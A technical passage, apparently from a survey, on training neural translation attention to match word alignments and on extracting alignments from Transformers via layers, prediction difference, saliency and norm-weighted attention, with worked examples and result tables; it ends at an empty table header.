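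Afterwards the model translates new sentences as usual. It gets no help from the aligner, which would need the finished translation.

If the aligner links a target word to one source word, attention is trained to put a weight of 1 on that source word. If it links the target word to several source words, the weight is divided equally among them. For example, when the aligner links *saw* in *we saw it* only to *gesehen* in *wir haben es gesehen*, the desired weights over the German words are 0, 0, 0, 1. If it also links *saw* to *haben*, they are 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5.

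Training attention to match alignments requires a rule for target words that have no link. Suppose the aligner finds no link for *of* in *fond of music*. Liu and colleagues copy the link of the nearest aligned target word, choosing the one on the right in a tie, so *of* gets the source word for *music*. Mi and colleagues link *of* to the marker that ends the source sentence, which works much like the empty word of the IBM models. Chen and colleagues state no rule. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, later applied no penalty at such words, so only the translation loss shapes the attention there.

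Mi and colleagues also tried smoothing the links with a bell curve, which gives some of the target weight to neighbouring source positions. With their narrow curve, and ignoring the end marker, *saw* would have a target weight of about 0.88 on *gesehen* and 0.12 on *es*. *Haben* would get almost nothing, because the smoothing depends only on distance in the sentence.

### How the penalty moves the weights

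Liu and colleagues compared three penalties on their development set, where the unsupervised model scored 38.7 BLEU. Squared error gave 39.4, a multiplication penalty that rewards overlap between the two grids gave 39.6, and cross-entropy gave 40.0. For one target word, the cross-entropy is

Δ = −Σⱼ α̂ⱼ log αⱼ

The attention weights come from a softmax over the scores eⱼ, so log αⱼ = eⱼ − log Σₖ exp(eₖ). Because the target weights add up to one, the penalty becomes

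Δ = −Σⱼ α̂ⱼ eⱼ + log Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Differentiating by the score eⱼ gives −α̂ⱼ from the first term and αⱼ from the second:

∂Δ/∂eⱼ = αⱼ − α̂ⱼ

The gradient on each score is therefore the weight minus the target. The table shows this for the row for *saw*, with *gesehen* as its only link and λ = 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for their larger corpus. The last column shows the weights after subtracting the scaled gradient from the scores once.

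| Source word | Weight | Target | Weight − target | Times 0.3 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wir | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| haben | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.386 |
| es | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| gesehen | 0.40 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.180 | 0.470 |

After one step, *gesehen* gets more attention than *haben*. Real training changes the network's matrices, not the scores themselves, and takes much smaller steps. If the aligner had linked *saw* to both words, the differences for *haben* and *gesehen* would be only −0.05 and −0.10, and the penalty would barely change how attention is split between them.

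The translation loss has its own gradient gⱼ on each score. If the scores could vary freely, training would settle where the two gradients cancel:

αⱼ = α̂ⱼ − gⱼ / λ

Suppose more attention to *haben* would still help the translation, with g = −0.06 for *haben* and 0.06 for *gesehen*. With λ = 0.3, *haben* keeps a weight of 0.20 and *gesehen* gets 0.80. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.06 and 0.94. The penalty therefore allows some attention outside the alignment if it helps the translation enough, and a larger λ allows less of it.

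Cross-entropy also corrects large errors much more strongly than squared error. If the weights for *saw* were 0.05, 0.84, 0.10 and 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient for *gesehen* would be −0.99. Half the squared error, the version Liu and colleagues used, would give −0.017, because its gradient is multiplied by the weight, which is only 0.01. This may be why cross-entropy did best in their comparison. But Chen and colleagues found squared error slightly better on product titles, so the choice probably matters less than the gradients would lead one to expect.

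### Three studies from 2016

The table shows BLEU with and without supervised attention, averaged over three test sets for the Chinese–English news data of Liu and colleagues and for the data of Mi and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Training pairs | BLEU without | BLEU with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese–English, news | 1.8 million | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese–English, travel | 30,000 | 35.9 | 40.7 |
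| Mi and colleagues | Chinese–English, mixed | 5 million | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | English–French, product titles | 516,000 | 18.6 | 20.2–20.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | German–English, talks | 165,000 | 23.4 | 23.8 |

On the news data, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.2 points, although the scores they list give 2.1. AER fell from 50.6 to 43.3 percent. GIZA++, which supplied the alignments used in training, scored 30.6, so the model closed a little over a third of the gap. In an unseen test sentence, the model put the highest weights for *but* and the full stop on the right source words, where the unsupervised model had failed. It had to do this before generating either word, so it had learned something about what to translate next. On the small travel corpus the gain was nearly 5 points, but Moses still scored higher, at 45.1.

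Mi and colleagues started from a stronger model, which already kept track of the source words it had covered. In their best system, the F1 of the model's links rose from 45.76 to 51.94 percent. The best of the aligners that supplied training links, itself trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences, scored 75.96. The system's whole improvement in F1 came from recall, which rose from 41.42 to 55.38 percent while precision fell from 51.11 to 48.90. Sharper attention alone could have caused this, because Mi and colleagues kept only links with weights above 0.2. But precision and recall both rose when the training links came from GIZA++ in one direction, so sharper attention is not the whole explanation.

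Longer output accounts for the whole BLEU gain from supervision on one test set, MT06, where the score rose from 35.59 to 36.95. BLEU penalizes short output by multiplying the score by a factor of at most 1, and supervision raised that factor from 0.92 to 0.96. Dividing it out leaves about 38.7 without supervision and 38.5 with it. On the other two test sets, of news and web text, the same calculation leaves gains of about 0.6 and 1.2 points. Longer output may still be a real improvement if the translations produced without supervision were leaving out source words.

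Chen and colleagues gained 1.6 to 2.3 points on product titles with every penalty and weighting they tried. On talks, BLEU rose by only 0.4 points. The translation edit rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference divided by the reference's length, got slightly worse, rising from 60.1 to 60.8. When they added supervision to a model that already had two other improvements, BLEU again rose by 0.4 points, but the edit rate fell from 59.4 to 57.7. The slightly worse edit rate in the first comparison may therefore have been due to chance.

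### Training for alignment first

Mi and colleagues also tried to separate the two tasks. They divided the network into an alignment part, which contains everything before the decoder state, and a translation part, which turns that state and the previous word into a prediction. In one experiment they trained the alignment part on the links alone, froze it, and then trained the translation part to translate.

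| Training | BLEU on MT06 | Alignment F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only (baseline) | 35.59 | 45.76 |
| Alignment, then translation with the alignment part frozen | 28.59 | 47.44 |
| Alignment, then both together | 35.71 | 51.21 |
| Alignment, then translation, then both together | 35.95 | 51.43 |
| Both together throughout | 36.76 | 50.97 |

The frozen model lost 7 BLEU points even though its attention agreed better with the human links than the baseline's did. The frozen part included the encoder, so this loss does not show that well-aligned attention harms translation. An encoder trained only for alignment has to supply enough information to find the right position, but its training does not reward keeping what a decoder needs to choose between *see* and *saw*, or between two senses of a noun. The small output network could not recover information missing from the encoder states.

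A cleaner experiment would freeze only the scoring network and let the encoder and the rest of the decoder learn to translate. Mi and colleagues did not run it, but their other results suggest the same conclusion. When they trained the whole network on both losses, translation quality recovered fully and F1 rose further. Among the models in the table trained on both losses together, the one with the lowest F1 translated best.

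### Agreement between two directions

A model whose attention is trained to match an aligner's output also learns the aligner's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues avoided using an aligner by training two models that translate in opposite directions and penalising disagreement between their attention matrices, an idea they took from the Berkeley aligner.

Cheng and colleagues chose a penalty that favours confidence as well as agreement between the two models. It multiplies the models' weights for each link, sums the products and takes the negative logarithm. The product is much larger when both models give a link a weight of 0.9 than when both give it 0.2. The squared difference is zero in both cases, so it doesn't reward confidence. On the validation set, the product-based penalty scored 32.65 BLEU, compared with 31.65 for squared differences and 30.74 for separate training.

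| Direction | AER, separate (%) | AER, joint (%) | BLEU gain on test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 54.64 | 47.49 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| English–Chinese | 52.49 | 46.70 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| English–French | – | – | 0.8 |
| French–English | – | – | 1.5 |

The 7.2-point drop in AER for Chinese-to-English translation is nearly the same as the 7.3-point drop Liu and colleagues got from GIZA++ links, on test sentences from the same collection. Much of the gain from supervision may therefore come from making attention more concentrated and consistent, which doesn't require an aligner. Joint training did concentrate the weights: the average entropy fell from 2.21 to 1.60 for *and*, and from 0.29 to 0.02 for *inspects*.

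Agreement does not guarantee correct links. Two models that put all their weight on the same wrong one-to-one links would receive the same agreement penalty as two that found the right ones, so only the translation losses favour the right links.

### Building in assumptions about alignment

Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, used the assumptions behind statistical aligners instead of the links those aligners produce. They gave the scoring network three more kinds of input. The positions of the source and target words let it learn a preference for the diagonal. The previous target word's weights around each source position let it learn that neighbouring words tend to stay neighbours, as in a hidden Markov aligner. The total weight that a source position and its neighbours have received so far is a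 rough measure of fertility, as in IBM Models 3 to 5.

Cohn and colleagues also constrained the total attention each source word receives over the whole sentence. In the grid for *we saw it*, *haben* receives 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.60 and *gesehen* 0.65. Translators drop some words and need several for others, such as Estonian *nõukoguga* (*with the council*), so pushing every total towards 1 would be too strict. The model therefore predicts a mean and a variance for each word's total from its encoder state, and training penalises unlikely totals.

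The results below are for Chinese–English with 44,016 training pairs, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No attention | 5.35 |
| Attention | 4.77 |
| With the three extra inputs | 4.56 |
| Also with constrained totals, from the start | 5.20 |
| Also with constrained totals, after ordinary training | 4.31 |
| Extra inputs and agreement between directions | 4.44 |

Constraining the totals from the start made the model worse than plain attention, probably because it restricted attention before the model had learned which words belong together. Adding the same constraint later gave the best result. Cohn and colleagues measured BLEU only by re-ranking the output of a phrase-based system. The gains over plain attention ranged from almost nothing on Romanian to 3 points on Chinese with several models combined. They did not report AER. Their heatmaps show more weight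 near the diagonal, but also more on the sentence-boundary markers once the totals are constrained, so the better predictions may not have come from better alignments.

### Supplying an alignment during translation

Supervised attention uses word alignment links only during training. In 2017, Alkhouli and Ney introduced a recurrent model that also uses them during translation, by including the aligned source position in the calculation of the attention scores. Because an aligner cannot link a target word that has not been generated yet, a second network predicts how far to jump from the previous source position, and the search compares combinations of source positions and target words.

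Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney (2018), in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, trained a larger version of this model. It scored 26.4 BLEU on English–Romanian, against 24.7 for ordinary recurrent attention, but 19.6 against 20.0 on Chinese–English. They then gave a Transformer an extra head that puts all its weight on the proposed source position. This raised BLEU by only 0.2 points on each language pair, to 28.1 on English–Romanian and 22.7 on Chinese–English.

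Perplexity fell much more, from 6.2 to 5.0 on English–Romanian. One likely reason is that the links for this measurement came from an aligner that had access to the reference translation, so each link also gave the model information about the next word that it does not have when it translates.

The extra head was more useful for enforcing a dictionary. In one Chinese sentence, a user wants *powerful* where both models would write *strong*. To apply the dictionary entry, the program must detect when the decoder is translating that word, which it does by finding the source word with the highest total attention. This was the correct word with the extra head, but the end of the sentence in the ordinary Transformer, which therefore never applied the entry. Using a dictionary built from the reference translations, Alkhouli and colleagues gained 3.8 BLEU points on English–Romanian with the extra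 head and 2.4 without it. Alignments can therefore be useful even if they hardly improve translation without a dictionary.

### One supervised head in a Transformer

Garg and colleagues returned to supervising attention during training, but supervised only one head in a Transformer. They chose one of the eight heads in the fifth of six decoder layers, because that layer's attention already matched alignments best, and gave its cross-entropy penalty a weight of 0.05. The other heads had no such penalty and could learn whatever attention reduced the translation loss.

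The training links can also come from a translation model's own attention, without a statistical aligner. Garg and colleagues first trained an ordinary Transformer in both directions, averaged the attention of the fifth layer and merged the two sets of links. In their larger German–English experiment, the merged set had a recall of only 29.6 percent, but 94.2 percent of its links were correct. A second model could learn from these links and apply what it learned to other words.

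They also let the supervised head use the whole target sentence. During training they run the decoder twice with the same parameters. They compute the translation loss from one run, with later target words hidden as translation requires, and the alignment penalty from the other, with the complete sentence visible. The table gives AER in percent.

| Source of the alignment | German–English | Romanian–English | English–French |
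|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth layer of an ordinary Transformer | 32.6 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Head trained on those links | 25.4 | 30.7 | 12.6 |
| The same, with the whole target sentence | 20.2 | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| The same, trained on GIZA++ links | 16.0 | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| GIZA++ | 18.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 |

The last two rows show that, surprisingly, the head beat GIZA++, the aligner whose links it had learned from. Garg and colleagues found that the head links pronouns to nouns more often than GIZA++ does. In one sentence it connected *them* to *Voraussetzungen* (*criteria*), a link the annotators accepted and GIZA++ missed. GIZA++ relies on how often two words occur together, while the Transformer also has the context that shows what *them* refers to.

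In the larger experiment, with 5.2 million training pairs, AER for the merged links fell from 54.8 to 16.4 percent. Translation quality barely changed, with BLEU staying at 33.1 from German into English and rising from 28.7 to 28.8 in the other direction.

### Why the translation gains varied

The gains from training attention to match alignments depend partly on the amount of training data. Garg and colleagues observe that earlier studies had found significant gains on small corpora and modest ones on millions of sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with a gain of 4.8 points on the smaller corpus and 2.1 on the larger. A small corpus gives a model few examples for learning which words correspond, and an aligner's links partly make up for this. But Chen and colleagues found the smallest gain on the smaller of their corpora, so the amount of data cannot be the only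 factor.

Chen and colleagues suspected that a model can learn to align talks on its own more easily than it can product titles. In titles, placeholders replace many numbers and specifications during translation. A program then uses the attention weights to restore the original text, so better attention improves the output even if the decoder chooses the same words. Mi and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also used attention to replace unknown words. Ghader and Monz found that attention follows alignments more closely for nouns than for verbs, which is another reason to expect larger gains on titles.

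Another possibility is that the penalty mainly makes training easier. Liu and colleagues point out that it acts in the middle of the network, close to the encoder, where the signal from the translation loss may be weak. Their supervised model scored much higher early in training and improved more steadily afterward. If this is the main benefit, the exact links should matter little, and scores did vary little between sets of links. The supervised model reached 39.6 BLEU on the development set with links from fast_align and 40.0 with links from GIZA++, compared with 38.7 without supervision. Mi and colleagues got 36.4 to 36.8 on MT06 with links from three aligner settings of different quality. None of the three 2016 studies trained on deliberately wrong links, which would show how much of the gain depends on alignment.

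A Transformer trained on millions of sentence pairs may also have little left to gain from alignment links. Bahar, Makarov and Ney found a similar result in *Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation*, where they made a Transformer predict from each source position separately and average the predictions. The alignment error rate in the last layer fell from 71.4 to 57.8 percent, while average BLEU gains over four translation directions ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points. They concluded that the better alignments had not led to better translations.

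### Alignment supervision in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses alignment supervision to train models whose purpose is to produce alignments. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how supervised attention led to Garg and colleagues' model and then to encoders trained directly as aligners. One use of these aligners is annotation projection, which copies labels, such as those marking names, from a sentence to its translation. Yang and colleagues train their aligner first on links that it predicts itself, with a constraint that the source-to-target and target-to-source alignments should match, and then on links marked by people. The constraint resembles Cheng and colleagues' agreement penalty, but Yang and colleagues' model does not translate.

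Alignments can also help to choose among attention heads without changing them. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system for simultaneous speech translation, which starts translating before the speaker has finished. GPT-5-mini aligns the words in a set of translated sentences, and the system keeps the eight heads of a Gemma language model that most often put their highest weight on the aligned source token. It uses these heads to decide which drafted words are safe to output. Even so, on average 81 percent of the attention from drafted words went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence.

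### Why a well-aligned head may not matter to the prediction

Supervision makes attention weights a more plausible explanation of the output, meaning one that looks right to people. The alignment penalty does not measure whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether the weights show what determined the output.

The structure of a Transformer makes the gap easy to see. Each head n uses its attention weights to form an average Hₙ of transformed encoder states, and the layer combines the heads through learned matrices Wₙ:

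output = Σₙ Hₙ Wₙ

The penalty depends on the attention weights of the supervised head but not on its matrix Wₙ. If that matrix were zero, the head could match the alignment perfectly and contribute nothing to the translation. Training need not go that far, but the penalty does not prevent it. Garg and colleagues deliberately left the model free to rely on other heads, and their unchanged BLEU scores are consistent with the model either using the supervised head or ignoring it.

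Their best alignments, with an AER of 16.0 percent, come from a decoder run that is given the complete target sentence, whereas the translation comes from a run that has only the words produced so far. The attention weights in the two runs can differ, so these alignments are not a record of the attention used to produce the translation.

A model can also depend too heavily on an aligned head. When Alkhouli and colleagues trained their Transformer with the extra head from the start, it performed poorly, and they suspected that it relied so much on the supplied alignment that the other heads became useless. They got better results by training an ordinary Transformer first and adding the head later. How much a model uses such a head therefore depends on how the model was trained, and cannot be determined from the head's attention weights alone.

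A recurrent model with a single set of attention weights cannot bypass them in the same way, but its encoder can adapt. Suppose the model needs information from both *haben* and *gesehen* to choose *saw*, and the penalty pushes all the attention onto *gesehen*. Joint training can keep both losses low by moving the relevant information about *haben* into the encoder state at *gesehen*. The heatmap then links *saw* only to *gesehen*, although the output still depends on both words.

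In newer models, too, the size of an attention weight does not necessarily indicate its effect. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied models that need surrounding sentences to resolve ambiguities. They used gradients to estimate how changes in each head's attention would affect the choice of the correct translation across 50 linguistic phenomena. The average attention a head gave to a relevant pair of words did not necessarily relate to the model's performance. Maka and colleagues take this as a sign that several heads had learned overlapping functions. If so, a head can attend to the right word while the model gets the same information from other heads.

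## Recovering alignments when raw attention misaligns

The 2014 model produces one row of attention weights for each output word. A Transformer whose decoder has six layers of eight heads produces 48, and none is designed to serve as the alignment. Averaging them all works badly. In 2019, Zenkel and colleagues tried it with a somewhat smaller Transformer and got an AER of 66.5 percent on the RWTH German–English pairs. Several groups then showed that such models contain far better alignments than their raw attention weights give.

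### One row of weights per layer

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, added up the heads within each layer and scored every layer separately. For comparison, they built a crude aligner from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

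The baseline links each target word to the source word with which it has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI). It uses no translation model, so attention that contains real alignment information should beat it. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) in percent for a Transformer with six decoder layers.

| Weights from | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 88.4 | 73.3 |
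| Layer 2 | 72.1 | 52.7 |
| Layer 3 | 56.7 | 45.2 |
| Layer 4 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| Layer 5 | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| Layer 6 | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| PMI, no translation model | 53.0 | 65.7 |

On German–English, every layer did worse than PMI. The last layer's error rate of 94 percent is about what random links would give in a sentence of 20 words. A Transformer with a single layer had an error rate of 48.6 percent, so alignment got worse with depth. Deeper models still translated much better, with BLEU on Chinese–English rising from 36.5 with one layer to 47.0 with six.

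Li and colleagues suggested that the lower layers are still building a representation of each word in context, while the higher ones respond to phrases and longer stretches of meaning. Timing probably also matters. The lower layers may align with the word the decoder has just read, as they did in Chen, Liu and colleagues' Transformer, but Li and colleagues assigned every row of attention weights to the next word, which would make such layers look useless.

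The error rate of Transformer attention therefore depends on the layer. On the same 508 sentence pairs, published figures for the usual way of reading alignments from attention range from 33.3 percent for a good layer to 94 percent for a bad one.

### Removing a source word

Li and colleagues also tried ignoring the weights altogether. If *saw* translates *gesehen*, then taking *gesehen* away should make *saw* much less probable. Their prediction difference for target word yᵢ and source word xⱼ is

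R(yᵢ, xⱼ) = P(yᵢ | earlier words, full source) − P(yᵢ | earlier words, source without xⱼ)

The program runs the model once on the full source sentence and once with each source word removed, then links yᵢ to the word whose removal makes the largest difference. In the invented example below, the decoder has produced *we* and could continue with *saw* or *have*.

| Word removed from *wir haben es gesehen* | P(*saw*) | Difference for *saw* | P(*have*) | Difference for *have* |
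|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | – |
| wir | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| haben | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| es | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| gesehen | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.85 | −0.45 |

*Saw* links to *gesehen* and *have* links to *haben*, whereas attention weights computed before the next word is known would give both the same link. The number for *have* and *gesehen* is negative because the sentence without *gesehen* means *we have it*, which makes *have* more likely.

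A network needs some input at every position, so "removing" a word means replacing it. Li and colleagues first averaged the results over random replacement words, drawn according to their frequency. AER on Chinese–English fell from 44.9 percent with one replacement to 41.7 percent with 50. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros gave 41.8 percent in a single run, perhaps because the model had been trained with random parts of its input set to zero.

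That result was better than the best attention layer's 45.2 percent but worse than fast_align's 36.6 percent. On German–English, prediction difference scored 42.8 percent, against 54.0 for the best layer and 26.6 for fast_align.

To find out why their method trailed fast_align, Li and colleagues also removed the target words already written, in the same way. The word that mattered most was a source word for about 70 percent of target words and an earlier target word for the other 30 percent. In *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*, the article *a* depends mainly on *is*, but the method still has to choose a source word for it and picks the one for *navigator*.

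| AER (%) | German–English, source-driven | German–English, target-driven | Chinese–English, source-driven | Chinese–English, target-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 33.9 | 65.2 | 33.0 | 63.3 |
| fast_align | 22.6 | 38.5 | 31.0 | 50.8 |

Li and colleagues concluded that translation models align worse than fast_align because of target-driven words. This fits the Chinese–English results, where the two methods differ by only 2 points on source-driven words. On German–English, the gap on source-driven words is still 11 points, so there must be another cause.

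Li and colleagues also ran the test that Ding and colleagues had considered best but too expensive, marking links by hand between 200 Chinese sentences and the model's own translations of them. Prediction difference had an AER of 20.4 percent on these, and fast_align had 25.2 percent. They did not score raw attention. Prediction difference evidently works better on words the model chose. One reason is that a word with a probability of 0.01 can lose at most 0.01 when a source word is removed, and noise can easily hide differences that small.

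Under forced decoding on German–English, the model's first choice also differed from the reference more often for misaligned words (35.6 percent) than for correctly aligned ones (23.6 percent). Li and colleagues took this to mean that alignment errors lead to translation errors. But an unusual reference word could cause both, because the model gives it a low probability, which makes its links hard to measure.

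### Gradients instead of removal

Removing words one at a time is slow. Ding and colleagues used gradients, which measure how a word's probability responds to a tiny change in the input. If w is the embedding of source word xⱼ, its saliency for target word yᵢ is

ψ(yᵢ, xⱼ) = ∂P(yᵢ)/∂w · w

Saliency is closely related to prediction difference. A linear estimate from the slope at w gives the probability at a zero embedding as P(0) ≈ P(w) − ∂P/∂w · w, so P(w) − P(0) ≈ ∂P/∂w · w = ψ. Saliency therefore estimates how much the probability would fall if the word's embedding became zero. Like prediction difference, it is computed for a particular target word, so it can give *saw* and *have* different links.

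The sign of the gradient also matters, but an earlier version of saliency discarded it by averaging absolute values. In the sentence *Wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur Rosinen herauspicken sollten*, that version gave *nur* (*only*) a high score for *should*. Ding and colleagues' version gave it a large negative score, meaning that *nur* makes *should* less likely. People would not link these two words, because they don't translate each other.

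A straight line is a poor estimate when the curve bends. Suppose that P(*saw*) depends on a fraction s of the embedding of *gesehen* as 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 8s)). The probability is 0.98 with the whole embedding and 0.02 with none of it, so the true difference is 0.96. But the slope falls from 1.12 at s = 0.7 to only 0.14 at s = 1, where a source word that matters much less could easily get a higher score.

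Ding and colleagues therefore used SmoothGrad, a method from image recognition. It computes the saliency 30 times, adding random noise to the embeddings each time, and averages the results. Some of the noisy copies fall where the curve is steep. The table gives AER in percent for translation from German into English. The convolutional model, an alternative to recurrent networks, processes a sentence in overlapping windows of words.

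| Model | Attention | Saliency without noise | Saliency with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| Recurrent | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

Without noise, saliency was worse than attention in two of the three models, and in the Transformer it was nearly useless. With noise, it beat attention in all three by 11 to 17 points, and in the convolutional model it slightly beat fast_align's AER of 28.4 percent. Noise alone does not explain the improvement, because averaging the recurrent model's attention over noisy copies raised its AER from 42.8 to 47.3 percent.

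Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the 508 test sentences, which gives the method a small unfair advantage. But they chose it using the Transformer, and the same setting worked for the other two models.

The result for the recurrent model is the most relevant to the 2014 heatmaps. The model's attention weights missed many links, but its output word probabilities were sensitive to the right source words much more often. This was also true for its own translations, where SmoothGrad lowered AER from 33.6 to 20.5 percent. A model that had learned no word correspondences could hardly produce these scores, whether or not saliency is a good standard for what determined an output.

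### Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector

Another method keeps the attention weights and adds what they leave out. A Transformer head averages transformed encoder states, and a single function f can stand for the whole transformation:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(hⱼ)

If f(hⱼ) is a very short vector, position j contributes almost nothing, even if its attention weight is large. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of each weighted vector, ‖αⱼ f(hⱼ)‖. The invented numbers below show the effect when half the attention for *saw* goes to the marker that ends the source sentence.

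| Source position | Weight | Length of f(h) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| wir | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| haben | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| es | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| gesehen | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The highest weight links *saw* to the end marker, while the longest term links it to *gesehen*. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in a German–English Transformer, which gave the end marker large weights but short vectors. They also found it in a non-translation model, BERT, where separators between passages tended to have shorter vectors when their weights were larger.

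They scored the best layer under both ways of reading a row and averaged the results over five training runs. AER is in percent.

| Row assigned to | Weights only | Weights × lengths |
|---|---|---|
| the next word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| the word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Taking vector lengths into account lowered AER by about 5 or 6 points. Assigning each row of attention weights to the word just read, and changing the layer to match, lowered it by 16 to 18 points. So short vectors explain some of the misplaced attention, but timing mattered more.

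The lengths also help in choosing a layer when no hand-made links are available. The layer with the largest average term was the best one for the word just read, but it gave an AER of 83.0 percent for the next word. Picking the single head with the largest average term was riskier, with an AER between 23.6 and 25.7 percent in four of the five training runs and 77.5 percent in the fifth.

The same arithmetic applies to the recurrent models, because the decoder multiplies the context vector by matrices before using it. The weights that Ghader and Monz found on punctuation could therefore have had less effect than their size suggests. Kobayashi and colleagues tested only Transformers, so this is a guess. A vector's length is an incomplete measure of its effect, since two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may raise the probability of a word other than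 the one the model outputs.

### Searching for weights that predict the word

In 2019, Zenkel and colleagues took a finished translation, searched for the attention weights that would make each of its words most probable, and read the alignment from those weights.

They did this with their extra attention layer, because it has to predict each target word from its context vector alone. They could not use the Transformer's own layers, where information about the next word can bypass the attention to the source. For each sentence pair, they held every parameter fixed and adjusted only the attention weights, using gradient steps that raise the probability of the known target word.

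Let uⱼ(y) be the score that source position j alone would give to word y. The gradient for the weight on position j is

∂ log P(y) / ∂αⱼ = uⱼ(y) − Σₖ P(k) uⱼ(k)

A weight therefore grows if its position gives the known word a higher score than its average score for all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose again that *haben* scores *have*, *saw* and *did* at 4, 0 and 3, that *gesehen* scores them at 0, 4 and 3, and that each has a weight of 0.5. *Saw* then has a probability of 0.21. The gradient is 1.42 for *gesehen* and −2.58 for *haben*. One step of size 1, the size Zenkel and colleagues used, raises the weight of *gesehen* to 1.92 and lowers that of *haben* below zero, which the method treats as 0. The probability of *saw* rises to 0.87. The new weights no longer add up to one, which Zenkel and colleagues allowed because it made the search easier.

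On German–English, three such steps lowered AER from 31.5 to 26.6 percent in one direction and from 27.1 to 21.2 percent with both directions merged. When the search started from random weights instead, the merged AER was 61.3 percent. Apparently, many different mixtures of source vectors can make a word probable, and most of them are not alignments, so the search only improves weights that are already roughly right.

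Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, wanted alignments for practical uses, mainly carrying formatting from a document into its translation. If part of a source sentence is underlined, the corresponding words should be underlined in the translation.

Their first addition was a preference for adjacent links. For each target word, the program adds up the weights in two-by-two squares of the attention grid, halves each sum and takes the largest result. Two diagonal links with full weight give (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and a penalty of −log 1 = 0, while an isolated link gives 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. Training the extra layer with this penalty lowered the AER of its ordinary weights from 34.2 to 27.8 percent. It also corrected the alignment of a sentence in which *we* and *wir* both occur twice. The researchers supplied this preference themselves,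 like the neighbour rule in a hidden Markov aligner, so the gain is weak evidence of what the translation model had learned.

They next searched for one grid that suits two models translating in opposite directions. They started from the average of the two models' attention scores and adjusted it to make the English words probable under one model and the German words probable under the other. This gave an AER of 17.9 percent, while merging the two models' finished links by rule gave 19.6 percent. Merging can only choose among links that at least one model produced, but the joint search linked *übereinstimmend* to *proven* in one sentence where neither model had done so by itself.

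Finally, they trained the extra layer on the links from this search, as Garg and colleagues had trained one head, and gave it access to the whole target sentence. AER from German into English fell to 16.0 percent, lower than the AER of the links used for training. With both directions merged, it was 16.3 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for GIZA++. The layer adds 700,000 parameters to the translation model's 15 million and leaves the translations unchanged.

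### Training a module on shifted attention

Chen, Liu and colleagues reached similar accuracy with fewer steps. Their Shift-AET trains a small module on the alignments from Shift-Att, their method of reading attention one decoding step later.

The module sits inside the decoder layer that aligned best. At each step, after the decoder has read the latest target word, the module compares the decoder state in that layer with the encoder states to produce weights for that word. These weights are its only output, so it cannot affect the translation. Training freezes the translation model and penalises only the module's departures from the merged Shift-Att links. The module adds 1.4 percent to the number of parameters.

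Choosing the layer also required no human-annotated alignments. Chen, Liu and colleagues aligned a validation set with every layer of a German–English model and every layer of an English–German one, then kept the pair of layers, one from each model, whose alignments agreed best. They selected layer 3 in both models, which also had the lowest AER on the test set.

When links from both directions were merged, Shift-AET beat GIZA++ on all four language pairs tested. On Chinese–English, its error rate was 17.2 percent, against 18.5 for GIZA++. In a single direction, GIZA++ was still clearly better on French, with an error rate of 7.1 percent from French into English, against 9.9 for Shift-AET.

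Shift-AET does not use later target words, unlike the guided layer of 2020, so it can align a translation while the decoder is still generating it. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this by making the decoder use dictionary entries taken from the reference translations. When the latest word is linked to a source word in the dictionary, the program replaces it with the dictionary translation. BLEU for English-to-German translation was 24.2 without a dictionary, 26.5 with links from ordinary attention and 28.0 with links from Shift-AET. Better alignment improved the output here because the program uses the links directly.

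### German–English results side by side

The figures below are AERs in percent on the 508 RWTH pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues reported the figures for prediction difference and layer 5 attention after rerunning both methods on their own Transformer. Ding and colleagues reported those for last-layer attention.

| Method | Uses the target word? | Trains new parameters? | German to English | English to German | Merged |
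|---|---|---|---|---|---|
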